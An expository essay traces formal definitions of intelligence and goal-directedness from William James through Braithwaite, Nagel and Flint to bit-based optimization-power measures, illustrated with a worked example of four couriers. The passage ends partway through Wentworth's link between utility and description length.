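# Formal definitions of intelligence as reaching goals by many paths and in many environments

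## The same goal by different means: the idea and the basic terms

One family of goal-based definitions holds that a system is intelligent to the degree that it reaches its goal by different means when circumstances change. The idea began in psychology, as a way to tell minds from mechanisms. Biologists now apply it to cells and embryos, and artificial intelligence researchers apply it to machines. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Several writers have turned the idea into formulas that score a system's intelligence. These formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, and much of the disagreement comes from choices that the informal wording leaves open.

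### William James's contrast

The American psychologist William James illustrated the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo is drawn to Juliet much as the filings are to the magnet, and he too moves in a straight line when nothing is in the way. If a wall is built between them, however, he climbs it or finds another way round. James wrote that the filings' path is fixed and whether it reaches the end depends on accidents, whereas with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

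The second pair is air bubbles and a frog, both at the bottom of a vessel of water. Both head straight up. If someone inverts a jar full of water over them, the bubbles stay stuck under its base, although a short descent to the rim would free them. The frog explores, swims back down, and gets out around the rim. To reach the air, it first has to move away from it, which is harder than continuing to push upward. Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, uses a dog behind a fence to make the same point.

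James concluded from these cases that when conditions change, an intelligent agent acts differently but reaches the same result, because its idea of the end helps to determine what it does. With inorganic matter, each change in conditions leads to a different result. He took "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" as the mark of mentality.

James did not think a useful result was enough to show a mind at work. Digestion and plant growth are useful, and most people suppose that blind mechanism produces both. Physiologists were more impressed when an animal achieved the same result after its machinery had changed. If acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that mere machinery could not do this, just as the right trigger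 of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James declined to say whether they were correct, and the argument looks weak, since a gunsmith could link the two triggers. A chapter later, he likened the same frog's movements to those of a jumping-jack. He also conceded there that an outside observer who judged only by the choice of suitable means would have to credit a blink with intelligence. The formal definitions mostly take this outside observer's position. They keep the fixed end and the varying means, but do not require an idea in the agent's head.

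An experiment with rats shows what such an observer can establish. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, describes how D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, trained rats to swim through a maze to food. He then put in a raised floor, so that the rats had to wade. If they had learned a chain of swimming movements, they would have had to relearn the maze. Instead, they adjusted in a single run and then did as well as before, so they had not learned a fixed sequence of movements. The result does not show what they had learned instead, or whether they had anything like James's idea of an end.

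### Who wrote "a fixed goal with variable means"?

Recent writers usually give James's view in one sentence: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) prints it as an epigraph signed William James and cites his 1890 book without a page number. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) says that James "offered" the definition and also cites the book without a page number. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) more carefully calls it "a definition attributed to William James".

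The careful version is the one to follow. The sentence does not occur in the chapter that holds Romeo and the frog. The nearest thing there is an exclamation, "Again the fixed end, the varying means!", and none of the three papers points to another passage. Most likely someone paraphrased James and the paraphrase later picked up quotation marks. It is a short step: Cziko quotes the exclamation accurately and then, in his own words, has living things "obtaining fixed goals by varying their actions". (Nothing shows that the later authors took the wording from him.)

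The paraphrase is fair to James's idea but changes two things. James offered a test for mentality, while the modern sentence defines intelligence. He was also mainly asking whether mind is present at all, though he mentions that psychologists had used the same test in arguing over how much intelligence lower mammals have. His successors want to know how much intelligence is present. *Collective intelligence* (2024) attributes to James a definition of intelligence as a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means, and *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which also claims to follow him, holds that intelligence comes in degrees. A test for presence needs only a clear case with mind and a clear case without it, but measuring a degree requires a scale, and a scale requires exact names for the parts of the idea.

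### The terms

A state is a complete description of how things are at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. For the frog, the position of its body in the water may be enough. Fields and Levin define a space as a collection of states with some notion of distance between them, and they apply the term to gene activity and body shape as well as to ordinary space.

The target set consists of the states that count as having reached the goal. For the frog, that is every position with its nostrils in the air, so the set has many members. Hartl and colleagues describe a goal as a target position, which corresponds to a set with one member. *On the construction of artificial general intelligence* (2025) counts as goals both the states that an agent tries to reach and those it tries to keep unchanged.

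A path is the sequence of states and actions from a starting state to a final state. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with new observations. In some definitions it also responds with rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. For the frog, the environment is the water and the glass. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, based on what the agent has observed.

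Policy and path are easy to confuse. "Swim up; if you hit something hard, swim down and sideways, then up again" is one fixed policy that produces a straight path in an open pail and a bent one under a jar. The varying means James describes are different paths, and the same policy can produce all of them.

The remaining terms deal with chance. A probability distribution is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one place among 16 equally likely ones takes four such questions, because each answer halves the number of places left, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Learning the place therefore gives 4 bits of information. In general, learning that an outcome of probability *p* has occurred gives −log₂ *p* bits.

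Entropy is the average of that quantity over a whole distribution:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the outcomes, and an outcome of probability zero adds nothing. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and with 16 outcomes it can be at most 4 bits, when all are equally likely.

### Four couriers

Suppose a dispatcher sends a courier to a depot, which is one of 16 places in a town where the courier could end up. Three roads, A, B and C, lead to the depot. Each day, either all three roads are open or exactly one is closed, and these four layouts are equally likely. Each layout is a separate environment, the depot is the only member of the target set, and the state that matters is where the courier ends up.

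The flexible courier always reaches the depot. It can do this with a very simple policy of taking road A and, if that is closed, going back and taking road B. The fixed-route courier knows only road A, and when that road is closed, it always stops at the same wrong place. The wandering courier is equally likely to end at any of the 16 places, whatever the layout. The misdirected courier finds a way through every layout and always ends at the station.

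| Courier | All open | A closed | B closed | C closed | Success rate | Entropy of the end place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | depot | depot | depot | depot | 1 | 0 bits |
| Fixed-route | depot | one wrong place | depot | depot | 0.75 | 0.81 bits |
| Wandering | any of 16 | any of 16 | any of 16 | any of 16 | 0.0625 | 4 bits |
| Misdirected | station | station | station | station | 0 | 0 bits |

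The success rate is the probability of ending at the depot, averaged over the four layouts. The fixed-route courier succeeds in three of the four layouts, so its rate is 0.75. The wandering courier's rate is 1/16 in every layout. Across the layouts, the fixed-route courier ends at the depot with probability 0.75 and at the wrong place with probability 0.25, so its entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits.

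When all roads are open, the flexible courier and the fixed-route courier end up in the same place. Their outcomes differ only when road A is closed, just as the frog and the bubbles behave alike until someone inverts the jar.

Success rates do not clearly separate the couriers in the bottom two rows. The wandering courier scores 0.0625 and the misdirected courier scores 0, but in a trial of ten runs the wandering courier has a (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52 per cent, chance of scoring 0 as well. The misdirected courier copes with every closure in town but has the wrong address. With the right address, this courier would do as well as the flexible one, provided that the same skill with roads works for reaching the depot. The wandering courier has no skill that shows in the results, so a different address would not help.

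Entropy separates these two, 4 bits against 0, but it depends only on how spread out the end places are, not on which places they are. It therefore gives the misdirected courier the same value as the flexible one, so neither number is enough on its own.

### What a formal definition has to settle

To write a formula, we must first define what counts as the target. If the dispatcher accepts any of four places around the depot, the wandering courier's success rate rises to 0.25 with no change in behaviour.

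Success rates also depend on which disturbances count and how much weight each one gets. The fixed-route courier's success rate is 1 minus the probability that road A is closed, so it can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the town. The flexible courier's policy of trying A and then B can also fail if two roads can close on the same day. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, require an intelligent agent to deal with a range of possibilities that it cannot wholly anticipate. Pezzulo and Levin likewise want flexibility to include ways of solving a problem that the agent was never trained in. Their example is a thirsty castaway who lights a fire to attract a passing ship. The courier example is an easy test by that standard because its four layouts are known in advance.

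A success rate also needs a baseline, meaning the distribution of outcomes, or the amount of search, expected without the agent's skill. A rate of 0.75 is impressive compared with a blind choice among 16 places, but not in a town where everyone knows road A. A penalty for effort also seems necessary, since a courier who keeps drawing places at random will eventually reach the depot, after 16 draws on average. If only arrival counts, that courier scores as well as the flexible one.

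A definition also needs to score misses. The success rate treats a parcel left next door to the depot like one left across town. It also gives nearly the same score to a wandering courier, whose misses are scattered, and a misdirected one, who consistently goes to the same wrong place. To tell them apart, the definition has to depend on where the misses fall, and whoever writes it must decide whether reliably reaching the wrong place deserves credit or a heavier penalty.

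That depends in part on whose goal the definition uses. The misdirected courier scores 0 if the goal is the dispatcher's, but 1 if it is the goal the courier's own behaviour seems to pursue, which is the station. James reports an argument by the German philosopher Liebmann that a slow clock obeys the laws of mechanics as strictly as the best chronometer. A man who says that twice four is two can notice his error, but nothing in the clockwork registers a mistake, so the clock is wrong only by the standard of the person who wants to know the time.

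## Reaching one end from many starting points and despite disturbances

In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define exactly what it means to reach "the same end by different means." They wanted a definition that would fit a torpedo as well as a rat, so it could not rely on desires or intentions. Most settled on some version of the same procedure: pick a possible end, vary the circumstances, and record when the system still reaches that end.

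### Steering by error

The discussion began with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

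Negative feedback guides the torpedo, which means that the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. It detects the target's direction, turns to narrow the gap, and repeats. If the target swerves, the gap changes and the torpedo changes course. One rule therefore produces many paths, much as one policy did for the frog under the jar.

A snake striking at a frog, by contrast, cannot correct its aim once it has started, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, and hold that reaching a goal requires some signal from the goal at some time, which for the snake is before the strike.

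Feedback does not guarantee that a system reaches its goal either. The 1943 paper describes a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. Each overshoot produces a stronger signal to turn back, so the machine swings further the other way, until it misses the light altogether. The paper reports the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. The paper offers no measure of how well a system does.

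### Braithwaite's set of conditions

In his 1947 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Teleological Explanation*, the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite introduced a way of counting that does not depend on the mechanism. He developed it in a 1953 book.

Take a system in a given initial state, such as a hungry rat, and list the sets of field conditions it might meet. A set of field conditions covers everything outside the system that affects what happens next, such as which passages of a maze are open. The rat's state and one set of conditions together produce one causal chain, which is the series of events that follows. Then choose an end, written Γ, and sort the conditions by whether their chains finish in it. Those that do make up what Braithwaite called the variancy:

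φ = {f : the initial state under conditions f produces a chain that ends in Γ}

Behaviour is plastic toward Γ if φ has more than one member, and the larger φ is, the more plastic the behaviour.

This lets an observer predict the end without predicting the route. If φ includes every set of conditions the rat is likely to meet, the observer can predict that it will get the food without knowing which passages will be blocked or how it will respond. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, reports that Braithwaite found such explanations interesting only where we may be unable to give a full causal account, as with the rat. Engineers can give such an account of a homing torpedo, so talk of its goals is just shorthand.

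For the couriers, the field conditions are the four road layouts. The layout doesn't determine where the wandering courier ends up, so suppose that this courier draws a number from 1 to 16 each morning and goes to the place with that number. If we also count the draw as a field condition, which stretches the term a little, there are 4 × 16 = 64 sets of conditions. The table assumes that the fixed-route courier's one wrong place is not the station.

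| Courier | Layouts ending at the depot, of 4 | Layouts ending at the station, of 4 | Conditions ending at the depot, of 64 | Conditions ending at the station, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 4 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Fixed-route | 3 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Wandering | depends on the draw | depends on the draw | 4 | 4 |
| Misdirected | 0 | 4 | 0 | 64 |

The misdirected courier is as plastic toward the station as the flexible courier is toward the depot. Braithwaite's construction does not include the dispatcher. Whoever does the counting chooses the end, Γ, and a courier's plasticity is undefined until they do. As Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness*, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted in 1950 that a weapon's organization could direct it toward killing innocent victims, whatever its designer intended.

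The fixed-route courier's score of 3 is harder to accept, because this courier always takes road A and gets credit for closures of B and C that never affected the trip. Braithwaite's count includes every condition under which the courier succeeds, whether or not the means vary. Salmon's summary distinguishes "plasticity", having more than one way to the goal, from "variancy", succeeding under many conditions. A stricter count would include only conditions that block the path the courier would otherwise have taken. In this town, only the closure of road A qualifies, so the flexible courier would score 1 and the fixed-route courier 0.

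The bare number is also easy to inflate. The wandering courier succeeds in only 4 of 64 sets of conditions, but because 4 is more than one, this courier counts as plastic toward the depot and toward every other place in town. Andrew Woodfield made the general objection in 1976 that any process seems to begin in many different ways if someone describes its start in finer detail than its end. Kodaj, who defends plasticity as an account of goals, replies in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (2023) that the start and the end need the same level of detail.

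A simpler solution is to measure the share of conditions in which the system succeeds, instead of the number. If every layout splits into 16 cases, successes and failures both multiply by 16, so 3 out of 4 becomes 48 out of 64, which is the same share. When all the conditions are equally likely, this share is the success rate.

### Sommerhoff and Nagel on disturbances

Gerd Sommerhoff required the response to track the circumstances, which rules out the fixed-route courier. His *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines a relation called directive correlation, which can be illustrated by a gun that tracks an aircraft. The aircraft's movement so far leads both to its position a moment later and, through the sighting gear, to the direction in which the gun points. The shell hits if the position and direction match.

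Suppose the aircraft had moved differently, changing both its position and the gun's direction. If the two would still have matched, and a mismatch would have meant a miss, then the gun's direction is directively correlated with the aircraft's position with respect to a hit. The wider the range of movements for which this holds, the stronger the correlation. Similarly, a road crew that closes road A causes both the blockage and the flexible courier's switch to road B after meeting the barrier. The fixed-route courier sets off along road A whatever the crew does.

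The American philosopher Ernest Nagel worked mostly with systems that hold steady, such as a human body that keeps its temperature near 37°C. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) sets out his 1961 analysis. Suppose a system has some property G, and the states of its parts together make up its overall state. A primary variation is a change in one part that would make the system lose G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" toward G if the other parts then change so that it keeps or regains G. When a person's surroundings turn cold, for instance, shivering makes up for the lost heat. The more primary variations a system can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

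Nagel also separated plasticity from persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting positions, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances that arise on the way. The four road layouts test only plasticity, because each one stays fixed all day. A fifth courier who reads the list of closures every morning, memorises an open route and follows it blindly would also reach the depot in all four layouts. But if a tree falls across road A at noon, a memorised route along it becomes useless, while the flexible courier turns round and takes road B.

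### The ball in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If someone pushes it, it rolls back. It seems both plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal. Richard Taylor, who replied to the 1943 paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, raised a similar problem soon after the war. *Teleology* credits him with the example of a pendulum that returns to rest after a gust of wind.

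Nagel replied that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms can occur at any engine speed, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built. The marble's position and the force that pulls it back can't be separated this way, because the laws of motion tie them together. Other writers required negative feedback, which also excludes the marble, since nothing in the bowl detects an error and corrects it.

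Both replies exclude the marble by using facts about the inside of the system. Two objects could then behave identically even though only one had a goal, and someone observing from the outside, as Braithwaite's count assumes, could not tell which one had it.

Kodaj replies, on the basis of behaviour alone, that the marble is not persistent. If barriers inside the bowl make it resemble a maze, the marble gets stuck on the way down, while a rat in a real maze finds another route. This is James's test with the jar again. It identifies something the marble lacks, but it does not draw a sharp line, because the marble does recover from pushes and a rat also fails if the walls are high enough and leave no gap.

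That favours another answer *Teleology* considers, that the marble is goal-directed, but to a very low degree. Recent work by Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock supports this answer. Rosenblueth and Wiener would probably have agreed, since in 1950 they were willing to call a magnetic compass goal-directed. The marble is a problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no test for goals, but anyone who measures goal-directedness on a scale can give it a low score.

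### Missed goals and rival goals

The philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that theories of this kind recognise a goal only through trial and success. A homing missile that follows a decoy seems to have had a goal it did not reach, and so do scientists who spend years searching for an element that does not exist. In the scientists' case, no path leads to the goal and no feedback can come from it. The 1943 paper's own example of a machine that always overshoots the light raises the same difficulty.

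We naturally explain people's goal-directed behavior by their intentions. Salmon goes to an Italian grocery to get fresh pasta, and this explains his trip even if the shop has sold out, because he wanted the pasta before he went. A missile has no desires, so its behavior can't be explained this way. Explaining goals by intentions also falls short of the plain causal account that Braithwaite and Nagel wanted.

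The usual fix is to ask what the system would have done. Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. On this view, if the cat would have caught a mouse that came out, then catching a mouse is its goal. Tugby collects counterexamples. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would have abandoned the hunt, even though it had been waiting for a mouse.

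One could also require that the cat's psychology stay the same, but this doesn't handle every case. A bird of prey may always miss because its prey casts confusing shadows, with no change in the bird. Ruling out every such obstacle means either writing an endless list or saying that the system reaches its goal unless something prevents it, which is true of anything. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than consisting in what it would do. This may be right about what a goal is, but it does not provide a scale.

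A scale needs less than this. Tugby mentions David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's (2008) proposal that an object has a disposition, such as fragility, if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. He counts it among the more promising proposals, though critics have called it trivial. Applied to goals, it leads back to the share of conditions in which the goal is reached. The salmon and the shadows count as failures among many successes, and a missile diverted by one decoy fails in one case. The search for a non-existent element is still a problem. Its share of successes is zero unless the list of conditions includes imaginary worlds where the element exists, and whoever draws up the list has to decide whether to include them.

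Scheffler also used the same cat to raise the problem of multiple goals. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so its crouching fits more than one goal. In another version of the problem, one event always accompanies another. For example, a rat touches the food with its snout every time it eats. Kodaj replies that such an event is either part of the goal or something an experimenter can separate from it. If the rat always defecates after eating, the experimenter can prevent that and see whether the rat still goes for the food. Kodaj dismisses inseparable accompaniments, such as the rat's heartbeat, as background conditions, but admits that the precise solution is not obvious.

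The separation test is sensible, but it needs new conditions, not just a count over the old ones. If the depot is beside a bakery, the four road layouts cannot show which of the two the flexible courier is heading for, though moving the depot might. Even with new conditions, a count cannot show whether a cat that would pursue both mice and cream was waiting for the mice or the cream, because it is plastic toward both. A formula avoids this problem if it takes the end as given. Otherwise the end has to be inferred from behaviour, which is a separate task.

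### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint used these ideas to explain what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team building a house. Flint described both as optimizing systems. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from any starting state in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

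Flint treats the whole arrangement, including the builders, the bricks and the site, as one system. Flint's definition depends on whether the system would still have reached its final state if it had been disturbed, while optimization power depends on how improbable that state was.

A simple example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, finds the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, moves x slightly downhill, and repeats. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393, and approaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable while they were running. If someone overwrites x with 0.5 in this one, the next values are 0.675 and 0.883, and the program still ends at 1.414.

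Flint's basin contains every number the computer can store, but some of these don't lead to √2. The function has another low point at −√2, so a guess of −1 ends up there, and a guess of 0 never moves because the slope is zero. With the step size above, a guess of 10 jumps to −186, and after that the values grow without limit. The program still fits the definition, but with a smaller basin. Any guess between 0 and about 2.6 leads to √2.

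A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, though Flint calls it a weak one. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a good enough robot will lift the ball over it. Flint compares such systems on three dimensions:

- **Robustness** is the range of disturbances that the system can absorb, both in kind and in size.
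- **Duality** is the extent to which an observer can tell the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it an optimizing system.

The robot and the ball are separate, and changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it push the ball to the top of the valley, whereas no tiny change would make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else. A tree is harder to classify. It grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and often does so again from a stump, but it has no separate part that drives this growth. Someone would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

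Which of these systems is more robust depends on the disturbance. The robot deals with barriers that would stop a bare ball, but flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it, while a bare ball has no memory to corrupt. Flint notes this new fragility but still ranks the system with the robot higher. That ranking is reasonable if barriers are common and flipped bits are rare, so it depends on a judgement about which disturbances matter.

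Flint's definition excludes some systems, such as a bottle cap. Daniel Filan had argued that certain definitions of optimization would absurdly include one, because it keeps water in a bottle when the water could be in many other places. Here the target set is the states with all the water inside the bottle. Water that escapes does not go back in, so the basin is no larger than the target set and the cap is not an optimizing system.

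### Objections to Flint's definition

One critic argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If a perturbation moves the system to another state in the basin, the system will still reach the target, because that is what being in the basin means. If it moves the system out of the basin, the definition doesn't require the system to reach the target. Without the clause, the definition is the standard one of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, and Flint acknowledges that the two concepts are very close.

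Flint requires the state to describe the complete physical system, so a new barrier is part of the state. If the state recorded only the ball's position, the clause would add something, because the barrier would change how the ball moves from each position and the old basin would no longer apply. The clause could also cover pushes that never stop. Someone who resets x to 1 after every step keeps the program inside its basin but prevents it from ever reaching the target. Flint sets no limit on how often pushes may come, but the critic is right about ordinary single pushes. A system's robustness then depends on the shape of its basin, meaning which features of the state can vary, and how far, before the system stops heading for the target.

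Other critics doubted that goals and solutions always have the form Flint requires. A program may find the best value of a function by solving an equation in one go. It has no series of guesses to disturb, yet it seems to be optimizing just as much as a program that improves its guesses step by step. And someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has a direction of improvement but no target set. Replacing the target set with a ranking of states would cover the traveller. Flint worried that almost any system could then look like an optimizing system, because whatever it does might count as moving up under some ranking.

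The size of the basin causes more trouble, because anyone can enlarge it by adding irrelevant variables to the description. Suppose that 16 starting states all lead to one target state. We then add ten two-position switches that have nothing to do with the process and all go to zero after the first step. Each starting state becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so the basin grows to 16,384 states, while the target set still has one member, with all the switches at zero. A less artificial case is a program that only sets a 64-bit variable to zero. It has 2⁶⁴ possible starting values and one final value, so it would count as a very powerful optimizer if the ratio between them measured optimization.

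The critic who raised this problem suggested choosing the simplest description of the states, but doubted that observers would always agree on the result. Another solution is to define the target only by what the goal concerns. If the goal concerns only the original 16 states, the switches can end in any setting, so the target set grows by a factor of 1,024 along with the basin and the ratio stays at 16 to 1. This works when the goal has been stated in advance, but it does not help an observer trying to infer the goal from behaviour, because the switches reliably go to zero and that could be the goal.

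The last objection is that decay can look like optimization. Left alone for long enough, a living tree will die from almost any starting state and despite most disturbances, so death might seem to be its target. A closed system also tends toward high entropy, with its matter and energy spread out evenly. Flint replies, for the universe as a whole, that nearly all possible states are high-entropy states, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. The universe is therefore at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

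Counting arrangements of atoms, as that reply does, also causes difficulties for the systems that Flint wants to include. One critic considered a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box of dirt and air. Growth releases heat, and entropy in a closed box does not fall, so a grown mushroom with warmer surroundings corresponds to more arrangements of the atoms than the original dirt and spores did. The target set is then no smaller than the set of starting states. Flint's argument about the tree avoids this by comparing the fully grown states with all possible arrangements of the atoms, of which they are a tiny part. The definition, however, compares them with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a living tree or seed.

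With a coarser description, the mushroom and the tree qualify again. If the state records only the shape of the tree and ignores the heat, many starting shapes lead to a few final ones. But a metal bar then qualifies too, because countless starting patterns of hot and cold all end at one even temperature. Death also becomes a small target if "dead" counts as a single state. Researchers who applied Flint's definition to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, ran into a similar problem. They first listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because stray live cells on it soon die out. They dropped the example when they realised that any finite pattern recovers from stray cells in the same way, so it would also have to count.

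## Measuring how small a target was hit

Optimization power measures how likely the system was to reach the target anyway, which the size of a basin does not show. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the idea behind it in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with a lift to the airport. A visitor to a strange city gets into a friend's car and can't predict which way the friend will go at the next junction, but is confident that the car will reach the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city, and only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, can plan, and knows the roads.

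Yudkowsky called this a remarkable situation, but some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on. Another said that nobody can trace a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" So an unpredictable route to a predictable end is not enough to show intelligence. The friend differs from the pinball because a car that turned at random would hardly ever reach the airport, while a ball on a slope nearly always rolls to the bottom.

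### From a ranking to a number of bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this comparison into a formula with two inputs. The first is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and allows ties. The second is a baseline probability distribution over the same outcomes. In the simplest case, all outcomes are equally likely, so we can count them.

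To score an outcome x, add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, including x itself, and take the negative logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

Here P₀ is the baseline. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and each additional bit halves the size of the target. Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions with two choices at each, and 4 of the 1,024 possible routes end at the airport. A driver who turned at random would arrive with probability 1/256, so arriving scores 8 bits.

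An action can lead to several outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) scores an action by its expected optimization power, which is the average of OP(x) over the possible outcomes x, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action.

For the couriers, the baseline is a blind choice among the 16 places, and the depot ranks first with the other 15 places tied behind it. A blind choice has a 1/16 chance of matching a courier who reaches the depot, so arrival scores −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. After a miss, every place ranks at least as high as the one reached, so that chance is 1 and the score is 0. The expected score is therefore 4 bits for the flexible courier, 0.75 × 4 = 3 bits for the fixed-route courier, 0.0625 × 4 = 0.25 bits for the wandering courier, and 0 bits for the misdirected courier.

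With only two ranks, the expected score is the success rate times 4, so it puts the couriers in the same order as the success rate does. But it also accounts for the size of the target. If the dispatcher accepts any of four places, the wandering courier succeeds four times as often, but each arrival now scores 2 bits instead of 4, so the expected score only doubles, to 0.5. The flexible courier's score falls from 4 to 2.

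A finer ranking gives partial credit for near misses. If the dispatcher ranks all 16 places by distance and the fixed-route courier's wrong place is the nearest to the depot, a miss scores 3 bits and the courier's expected score rises to 3.75. The wandering courier's expected score also rises, to about 1.23 bits, even though it does exactly what the baseline does. An expected score above zero therefore doesn't prove skill, because lucky outcomes raise the average and there are no negative scores to offset them.

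If the ordering is unknown, Flint's worry about rankings applies again, and almost anything can look like success. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 flips, and someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. His test is whether the supposed goal shortens the total description of what happened. Naming the 30-flip sequence as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30, so nothing is gained. Listing where the flexible courier ends up on ten days takes 40 bits at 4 bits a day, but naming the depot once takes about 4 and covers all ten. Yudkowsky adds that there must be no simpler description without a goal. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition, because "always heads" describes what it does without mentioning a goal.

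### Why utilities are harder to use

An ordering of outcomes does not show how much better one is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the two positions are equally likely at baseline, setting the switch correctly counts as one bit, the same as making a coin land heads.

This can also give the worse of two plans the higher score, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show in a follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023). Suppose three outcomes with values of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely at baseline. A safe plan always gets the middle outcome, so its average value is 3 and its score is −log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.58 bits. A risky plan gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, so its average value is 2, but its expected score is half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits.

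The values in that example are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. As with temperature, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization either.

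The natural way to include utilities is to replace the share of baseline probability with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, but this share changes when the same constant is added to every utility. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total. Adding 10 to each utility reduces its share to 14/37.

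MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to remove this problem by measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y ]

Shifting or rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but the score now depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. If the depot has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0, all the baseline's expected utility comes from the depot, so the fraction for arrival is 1 and arrival scores 0 bits, which is already a bad result. Adding a seventeenth outcome, an explosion with probability zero, raises the score for arrival to 3.09 bits if the explosion's utility is −1, and to 4.00 bits if it is −1,000,000.

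Such an outcome raises the score toward the value that the ordering alone would give, because a very low minimum makes all the real outcomes count almost equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead describes it as making the score arbitrarily low. Either way, the defect is serious, because the couriers' scores should not depend on an explosion that never happens. Measuring from the baseline's average utility instead of the minimum doesn't work either, because the denominator is then always zero.

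### Wentworth's equivalence

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility with bits in another way, using the lengths of descriptions in an efficient code. Such a code gives likelier states shorter descriptions, with about −log₂ P bits for a state of probability P. Morse code works this way, with one dot for the common letter "e" and four symbols for the rare letter "q".

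Wentworth's step is to choose the probabilities by what the agent wants instead of by what is likely. States with high utility get high probabilities, and so short descriptions:

P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) ÷ Σ 2^(αu(y)) over all y

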